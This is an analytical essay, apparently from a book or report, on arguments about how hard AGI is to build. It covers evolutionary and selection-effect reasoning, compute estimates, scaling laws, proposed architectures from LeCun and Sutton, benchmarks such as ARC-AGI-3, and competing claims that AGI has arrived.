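Natural selection produced human brains without a theory, a specification or a goal. Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued from this that people should be able to produce human-level AI fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the steps that such an argument needs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
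2. Producing it is therefore not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. If so, producing it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. Engineers will therefore probably do it before too long.

Line 3 assumes that engineers are good at finding solutions, and evolution provides no evidence about that. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need the argument, because she will expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

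Their main objection is to line 2. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them. People therefore can't infer from their existence alone that intelligence was easy to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

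Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. All of the small group would be in those rooms but only 1% of the large group would, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for a larger population. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning it cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

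Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can all but rule out that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, since there would be vastly more people like her if it were easy. But the same reasoning makes her certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like her, provided she thought this was at all possible to begin with. Many philosophers think nobody should be able to reach such a conclusion by reasoning alone. On the self-sampling assumption alone, the existence of humans is no evidence either way about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

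### Octopuses and locks

Animals that are not our ancestors offer evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve, because observers must find that it evolved in their own line but need not find that it evolved in another. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large brains, good memories and some use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are another case. So the evolution of fairly clever animals from one with a worm's nervous system was probably not a freak event.

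Shulman and Bostrom point out limits to this argument. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't develop into anything like a human's, just as a chess program plays superbly but can't be extended to other tasks. The common ancestor might also have had some lucky feature that all these animals inherited. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins already present in the common ancestor. And no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

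The timing of evolution provides another clue. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The two hardest locks take 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. They spent about equally long on each of the two hard locks, a fraction of an hour, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. They also had about as much time left after the last lock as they spent on each hard one.

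The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so intelligence evolved with about a fifth of the time left. If it required n hard steps, each typically taking longer than a planet stays habitable, then among planets where evolution succeeds, the share that finish within the first 80% of the time is 0.8ⁿ. That share is 21% for seven steps, 1% for twenty, and one in five billion for a hundred. Evolution on Earth therefore probably didn't require dozens of such steps.

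Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This fits Deutsch's guess that AGI might be a single idea away. But that step could still have been enormously hard, because people who managed to open a lock that takes a million years on average would give the same accounts as people who opened any other hard lock.

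The physicist Brandon Carter drew a less encouraging conclusion from the same timing. He argued that the time needed to evolve intelligence is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared on Earth long ago. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence is rare even on planets like ours. This does not necessarily make AI hard to build, because the rare steps may have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which an engineer can skip.

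So the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but evolution is still moderate evidence that a path of small improvements leads from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. It is weaker evidence that such a path leads from there to general intelligence.

### The cost of running it again

A more literal version of the argument is that people could evolve an AGI inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would cost by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and giving each of them a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons makes 10^24. They multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life, and a billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is

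10^25 × 1,000 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^44 operations.

More detailed neurons would raise this by up to seven orders of magnitude, and cruder models could lower it by about three.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a lower estimate in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She assumed an average of 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with about as much computing power as a nematode worm, and calculated that rerunning evolution would take roughly 10^41 operations. That is about 200 trillion times the largest published estimate for training a single AI model, which is about 5 × 10^26 operations. If that training run cost $500 million, rerunning evolution at the same price per operation would cost about 10^23 dollars, or nearly a billion years of world economic output.

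Cotra treated her figure as an upper bound because engineers could avoid most of evolution's waste. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Animals died of infections and droughts regardless of how clever they were, and a bigger brain often required more food than it helped the animal get. The same lethal mutations also keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, give simulated animals a series of gradually harder tests, and stop simulating any that were clearly failing.

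But 10^41 may not be an upper bound, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals live in. That could be small if abstract puzzles are enough, or impossibly large if the physics has to be realistic. The bound also holds only if evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky. If only one planet in a million produces intelligence, an engineer who copied evolution faithfully would expect to need a million runs.

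Nobody knows how much computation the engineer could save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If it is 5, Cotra's figure still implies a search two billion times larger than any published training run. If it is 25, a single advanced chip could finish the search in about ten seconds. Nobody has evolved an AGI with so little computation, so the largest savings must be very hard to find, if they exist at all. The calculation does estimate how much computation it would take to build an AGI this way without understanding it, but the amount is far too large for the method to be practical.

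### Deep learning as a search

Training a neural network is also a search for parameter settings that score well, but it is far better directed than an evolutionary search, which would change the parameters at random, run the network again and keep the change if the score improved. Measuring how each of 100 billion parameters affects the score this way would take about 100 billion runs of the network. Training programs use calculus to find the effect of every parameter at once, with about three times the computation of a single run.

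Training works only if someone can score the network's results and small changes to its parameters produce small changes in the score. Predicting text meets both conditions. The developers don't have to know what the network needs to learn, just as a farmer can breed corn with larger cobs without knowing which genes make them larger.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI has repeatedly advanced without relying on human understanding of the task. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in what people knew helped at first, but researchers eventually did much better with general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning. He found the lesson bitter because it meant much of the ingenuity put into the earlier methods had been wasted.

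Sutton's examples are good evidence that people can often build a machine that does a task without understanding the task, but they don't show whether this holds for AGI. In all four fields, researchers could tell quickly whether a program had got the right answer, which is not true of much of the work an AGI would do. The winning methods also contained human ideas. For example, image recognition networks long used layers that check every part of a picture for the same pattern, because their designers knew that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. The lesson also gives no estimate of how much computation any given task needs.

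### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws seem to fill that gap. They are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's average error falls as developers use more parameters and more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found that the average penalty per token was close to

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the penalty to 1.81. Because the penalty is −log p, this means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%. Even with unlimited parameters and data it would stop at about 18%, since nobody can fully predict what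 a writer will put next.

These predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final penalty from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. But nobody can tell from a drop of 0.13 whether the larger model will be able to prove a theorem or notice its own mistakes. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a model could get much better at the few that require hard reasoning while its average penalty barely changed.

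Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the error falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right. At 90% accuracy per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who measured only finished tasks would think the model had acquired a new skill. Developers who know this can measure the steps instead. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some programming problems in advance, though it reported that other abilities were hard to predict.

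A company can therefore use a scaling law to estimate fairly well what prediction error it will reach for a given amount of spending, but not whether any amount would produce an AGI. To estimate that, somebody would have to know whether a low error is enough for an AGI and, if so, how low it must be.

### A theorem about learning to behave like people

Some cognitive scientists think they can prove that this kind of search will fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) published what they call the Ingenia theorem. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but argue that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples in any realistic amount of time.

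The thought experiment concerns an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real company. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The program she finds must stay below a certain size, but it needs to match human behaviour only slightly better than random guessing would, and she needs only a modest chance of finding it.

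The theorem is that her task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. No method solves every case of an intractable problem that quickly. The time might instead double with each unit of size, which would mean about 10^30 steps at size 100. In her task, the size is the length of the description of a situation. The theorem depends on a conjecture about hard problems that almost all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

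The proof uses a puzzle that other researchers had already shown to be intractable. The solver gets random strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the strings, treating them as situations and their labels as human behaviour, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it kept failing, there is almost certainly none. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

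They infer that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but which rigorous tests will show to be wrong in an enormous number of situations. They think learning each part of the mind separately wouldn't help, because putting the parts together would be intractable.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof is about a different problem from Dr Ingenia's. He explains that the proof needs a learning method that works on any data a fast program could generate, including the artificial strings in the puzzle. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, so it could succeed there and fail on the puzzle without contradiction.

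Guerzhoy shows that the proof rules out too much by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images that researchers use to test computer vision. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, a trivial task.

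The photographs are learnable because they have structure. Neighbouring points usually have similar colours, and objects consist of parts. A learning method can succeed if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some patterns before others. Human behaviour has structure too. People usually speak in grammatical sentences, and a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle hopeless because puzzles of its general type are hard in the worst case, even though that puzzle may belong to an easy group.

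One could try to repair the theorem by finding a part of human behaviour that has no learnable structure. People can encrypt messages by hand, for instance, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the secret key. But an AGI wouldn't need to predict it, so Guerzhoy thinks a repair would require unlearnable behaviour that matters. His objection to the theorem still seems decisive, although he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable and agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

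Even a repaired theorem would not settle whether AGI can be built. Intractability concerns how fast the computation needed grows as situations become more complicated, and an AGI has to handle only situations about as complicated as those people face. It also wouldn't have to learn by imitating people. A machine that proved theorems in a way no human would think of could still do a mathematician's work.

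### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, accused the field of a "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He argued that researchers would get a program to do something simple that had once required intelligence, then assume that more of the same work would lead to full intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Each branch does bring the monkey measurably closer, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees.

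Dreyfus was right about the programs he first criticized, which followed rules that people had written. Researchers in the 1960s expected to extend them from toy problems to everyday life, but mostly couldn't. His objection also applies to scaling laws and METR's growing time horizons, because error could fall smoothly and time horizons could grow even if current methods stop short of AGI.

On the other hand, some steps that a sceptic could have mocked did lead to success. The Wrights' gliders had no engine and stayed up for seconds, but the brothers were learning to steer, which was what powered flight still lacked. Dreyfus's argument shows that early progress doesn't guarantee success, but such progress can still be evidence. If a method has gone from labelling photographs to writing software, it would be odd not to become more optimistic about it. Judging whether it will lead to AGI requires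 identifying something an AGI needs and asking whether the method is getting closer to providing it.

### Sutskever's forecast

Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 that he thinks the missing thing is reliable generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Sutskever helped build the 2012 network that learned to label ImageNet, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

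In *Ilya Sutskever*, a transcript published by Patel, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says language models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find. This would explain why a model can do very well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce another and then bring the first one back.

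He called the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies could invest with little risk because a known recipe gave better models whenever they added data and computing power. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought AI was returning to an age of research. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that people were talking about systems "that we don't know how to build". Yet when Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then surpasses people, he answered 5 to 20 years.

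These statements are consistent because a person can expect researchers to discover something within 20 years without knowing what it is, just as a doctor may expect a treatment for a disease that nobody can yet treat. Sutskever also has reasons to think there is something to find. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared them for that by giving them good eyesight, but it can't have prepared anyone for computer programming. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just inherited knowledge, and calls them "a proof that it can be done". He allows that human neurons might do more computing than scientists think, which would make the method harder to copy.

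But this is the argument from brains again, and it supports 5 to 20 years no better than 50 to 200. When Patel asked how developers should change their training to get this kind of learning, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. His company exists to find out whether his ideas work, and he said it had made good progress. Outsiders can't check any of this, and investors have given him billions of dollars on the strength of it. His record is still a reason to take his guess more seriously than a stranger's.

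If he is right that current methods will stall, extending the trends in prediction error and task length won't give a date for AGI. His dates would then have to come from a view about how quickly researchers find new ideas, which he didn't offer.

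## Proposed designs and what existing systems lack

Sutskever has not shared his ideas, but other researchers have described what they think an AGI would consist of. Some of the parts they name are already in daily use, but others are barely specified, and nobody knows how to build them.

### A language model with tools and notes

The largest AI companies are mostly trying to build artificial general intelligence with the design they already sell. Developers train a language model on text and then by reward. An ordinary program, called a harness, passes the user's request to the model. If the model responds with a command, such as a web search or some code to run, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This continues until the model produces a final answer.

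A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so long jobs need some memory outside it. Older harnesses had the model summarise its work whenever the window filled up, and a summary could leave out something important, such as why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI described a new method for its programming tool, Codex, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the old windows for anything missing from the notes.

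Every part of this design already exists, but people disagree about whether it needs another part. Its supporters expect more training, better tools and better notes to be enough. Sceptics point out that the model's parameters are frozen, so anything it learns on a job has to fit into text it can reread later.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Meta. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in May 2025 that nobody will get to human-level AI just by scaling up language models. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an alternative design with six modules.

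| Module | What it does | How much of it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera images and other input into a compact description of the world's current state | Works on video |
| World model | Predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action | Works for short, simple movements |
| Cost | Scores how bad a predicted state is, using built-in drives and a learned estimate of later trouble | Works when the goal is a picture. Nobody has worked out a suitable set of drives |
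| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states | Simple versions exist |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Works a few steps ahead |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other five modules for the task and sets subgoals | Little more than a name |

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The world model predicts the state after each one, using sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), and the cost module adds up C(s) over the predicted states. The actor adjusts its proposal to lower the total, carries out the first action, observes the result, and plans again.

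The world model is hard to train because nobody can give a probability to every possible next frame of a video. A language model can do this for the next token because there are only around a hundred thousand possible tokens, but even a tiny grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,000 possible versions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says the answer is to predict an abstract description that leaves out whatever is unpredictable. A driver, for example, predicts that the car ahead will brake and ignores how the leaves beside the road will move. LeCun's method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to produce these descriptions and another to predict them. The main difficulty is that the first network can give every image the same description, which makes the second network's predictions always correct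 but useless.

Meta published its second video version, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025. Its researchers trained it on over a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, the system chose the arm movements whose predicted result was closest to that picture. The arms picked up and placed objects in two laboratories from which the system had no training data. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects.

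Several of LeCun's modules can work together on a job that takes seconds. For longer jobs he wants a stack of world models, in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. In 2022 he left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, though breaking tasks down is a large part of planning a research project. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to pursue these ideas, and he still thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing. He scorns claims that a small team working in secret will find them within a few years.

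### Sutton's OaK

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, presented another design at a conference in August 2025. He calls it OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. The knowledge consists of learned predictions about where each option leads. An OaK agent gets no data from people. It learns from its own experience and a reward, and repeats five steps for as long as it runs:

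1. It constructs a feature, something in its input worth noticing. For a robot, this could be "next to the charger".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true without giving up too much reward.
3. It learns an option that does this.
4. It learns to predict what the option leads to and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It plans with these predictions, treating each option as a single move.

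The agent keeps the features that turn out to be useful for planning and builds more abstract ones from them. LeCun left open where subgoals come from, and OaK offers an answer by having the agent derive them from its own features. This also partly answers Deutsch's complaint that machines pursue only aims that people give them, though the reward stays fixed.

Researchers have made options and planning work in small artificial worlds. Sutton acknowledges that two necessary parts don't exist yet: a good way to generate new features and a neural network that can keep learning reliably. In experiments on the second problem, later published in *Nature*, he and his colleagues trained a network on a long series of easy tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photographs apart. The network gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th,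 about as good as a much simpler method that can't learn complicated patterns. They could mostly prevent this by regularly resetting a few little-used units, but they tested the remedy on networks far smaller than a modern language model.

### Many specialists instead of one mind

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019 that general ability need not belong to a single machine. He described a collection of AI services that each do a limited job, with services that specialise in AI development building new ones for new kinds of task. In December 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind called a similar arrangement "patchwork AGI", and thought it might appear before any single general system. To write a financial report, one agent could divide up the work, another find company filings, another extract the figures, and another do the calculations.

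Companies already run groups of agents like this, most of them copies of a language model with different instructions and tools. Drexler's proposed system could also add any new service on demand, which these groups cannot do. AI does some of the work of developing a new model, but people still make many of the decisions.

Dividing work among specialists also can't supply an ability that none of them has. A hundred people who don't know Japanese can't translate a Japanese novel by taking a chapter each. If every agent in a group forgets what it learned yesterday, the group keeps only what its members wrote down. Still, Drexler's argument is a good reason to look for AGI in groups of models working together as well as in individual models.

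### Scores for ten abilities

Working out what today's models lack requires deciding what a general intelligence should be able to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points.

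| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues also keep a page for official scores, which in August 2026 still listed only these two models.

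A score of 57% doesn't mean that developers have done 57% of the work. The last few abilities could take longer to develop than all the others, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Adding the scores can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it stored no new memories. Multiplying the ten scores instead would have given both models zero.

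*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, credits this definition with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking the abilities a system already has. But the paper finds that the definition doesn't settle whether answering questions when prompted is enough. A person can do well on every test in the battery and still be very bad at running a six-month project.

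Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott go through the gaps one by one in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They expect ordinary research and engineering to close almost all of them, but think that storing long-term memories will take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. These forecasts are informed guesses, though test results support some of them. For example, GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test of factual recall, while Anthropic's models did so far less often, so at least one company had already found ways to reduce the problem.

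### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, uses a very different measure. Its test ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch, and people can solve all of them. The test also takes into account how many actions a player uses.

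Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the best model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the same kind of harness and 99.9% on another.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the harness condenses long histories using features that OpenAI designed. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the second harness however much reasoning it did, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one, depending on the setting.

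Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that OpenAI's rivals can't use this special harness. That is a fair objection to comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness, but a weaker objection to the claim that Astra learned the games, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and uses the standard harness to compare companies.

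A better reason for caution is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize also publishes some of the games, so developers can train their models on similar ones. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is therefore strong evidence of progress on such puzzles, but weaker evidence about anything else.

### Learning from few examples

A person who hears or reads ten million words a year has encountered about 200 million by age 20. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is over 50,000 times as many words.

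Some sceptics argue that no amount of computing can make up for this inefficiency. More computing lets a developer process more examples, but the developer still has to obtain them. A computer can generate endless practice in chess or programming and score the results, but it can't do that for psychotherapy or business negotiations, which are rarely recorded. Conditions also change. If a company's competitors adopt a new strategy, a good manager adapts after seeing it once or twice. A system that needs thousands of examples won't have enough before the strategy changes again. On this view, scaling produces a large collection of fixed skills, but an AGI would need the ability to acquire new ones quickly.

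The argument is strong against a system that learns each skill separately, but weaker if training on trillions of tokens also teaches the model how to learn. A language model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its context window, without changing its parameters. The initial training would then be needed only once, a little like the evolution that prepared the child's brain before she heard her first word.

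ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for this so far. Using OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the number of actions measures only how much experience Astra needed, and the whole run cost about $17,000. ARC Prize estimates that in a 90-minute session of about nine games, a person's brain uses energy that would cost 0.6 cents as electricity. If computing keeps getting cheaper, this difference in cost will matter less.

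Models can now learn some new things from very little experience. It remains doubtful whether they can do so in a workplace, where nobody has designed the problem to be solvable and feedback may come months later or never. Sutskever's example of a model that fixes one bug by bringing back another suggests that a model that learns quickly in one setting won't necessarily do so in another.

### Remembering what it learned

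New employees usually become more useful over their first year, but a model with frozen parameters is the same on its thousandth job as on its first, apart from any notes it can consult.

Hendrycks and colleagues call using large context windows in place of memory a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a weakness. They think this will fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience, and suggest a separate module that continually adjusts the model's parameters. In *Continual Learning*, Henning gives the example of a home robot that loses information once its context window overflows, so it can't remember which plants it watered last week.

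A searchable archive like the one OpenAI built for Codex should solve the problem of the plants. Astra's 62.7% also shows that a model can do well with notes alone. But notes preserve facts better than skills. H.M., the patient who lost most of his hippocampus, scored above average on intelligence tests after his operation, and he could have checked a notebook to see which plants he had watered. The notebook could not have made him an experienced gardener, because each morning he would have had to work out from his notes what an experienced gardener sees at a glance.

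A model reads much faster than H.M. could, so it might manage with notes where he couldn't. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says that Astra lost what it had learned in the games when each run ended. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) says that Astra invented a shorthand to keep track of the games but could not carry it from one task to another and improve it. Both describe a limit of the test setup, and a better archive might remove part of it. Changing the parameters during use would be a more complete solution, but developers would have to prevent the network from forgetting old skills, or from slowly losing its ability to learn as Sutton's did.

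### Understanding the physical world

LeCun thinks that AI needs to understand how the physical world works and that text is a poor source of this understanding. Babies learn at around eight or nine months that unsupported objects fall, and he describes them throwing toys off a high chair to check. The best evidence for his view comes from IntPhys 2, a Meta test in which models judge whether the events in short videos are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott reported in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance.

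Models improved rapidly on other spatial tests. On part of a test developed by Apple, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. Some of the remaining errors seem to come from misreading images more than from faulty reasoning. On a visual IQ test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of each puzzle than when given the picture.

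LeCun also argues that a language model doesn't plan by imagining the results of different actions, as his actor and world model would. Astra did something quite close to this in the games. With a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs that represented a game's rules, searched for a winning series of moves, and checked its predictions against what happened. LeCun distinguishes pure language models from systems that generate many answers and select the best, so he might reply that Astra with this harness is no longer a pure language model. In that case, his criticism doesn't apply to the systems companies now sell. It still applies to the physical world, where the rules are too complicated to write as a short program.

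How much a lack of physical understanding matters depends on the job. A mathematician can do most of her work without knowing how a wet glass behaves on a sloping table, but a mechanical engineer needs that kind of knowledge. A machine without it could do a great deal of intellectual work, but would fall short of doing virtually all of it.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a real job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to a similar outcome.

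Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Astra also came out two months later. Still, the pattern matches METR's finding that models do worst where success depends on judgment. Huxiu describes another example, in which an AI system managed a small San Francisco shop by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months. A human manager could have made the same mistakes, but most owners would have replaced her sooner.

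### Whether AGI has already arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that AGI already exists. Their fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth across many fields and enough depth in each, and the best language models have both. Since we call people intelligent although nobody is good at everything, they thought it unfair to demand perfection of a machine. They also thought that learning slowly doesn't count against a system that has already learned.

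When Astra was released in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back and decide that AGI was created at about that time, possibly with that model. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, but he didn't define it. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had said AGI was achieved in the sense that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

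ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI, although it had just given Astra its highest score ever. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also rejected Huang's claim. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

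Forrester, a consultancy that sells advice about AI, accused Marcus of changing the standard for AGI. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, but he judged Astra by the ten criteria from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of those describe superintelligence. Forrester's own definition requires software that can learn new skills, collaborate, and build tools as it pursues goals in different fields. Forrester concluded that Astra only just reaches the lowest of the definition's four grades. It published the definition in August 2025, so the definition was not written to fit Astra. But the standard is low, because a system can reach the lowest grade while working in a single field under close supervision, which is not what most people mean by "general".

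LeCun objects to the term AGI. He thinks human intelligence is specialised too, since a $30 gadget can beat nearly all of us at chess, but he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field. The computer scientist Julian Togelius calls AGI a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's ETA*. The term never had an agreed meaning. According to Huxiu, Shane Legg suggested it for a book title in the early 2000s, and he and his colleagues learned a few years later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

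People could still dispute whether AGI exists after it had arrived, although Huxiu argues that its arrival would end the dispute. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, even after learning more about them. Chen and his colleagues could accept every test result that Marcus cites and still say that AGI exists, because he sets requirements for AGI that they don't.

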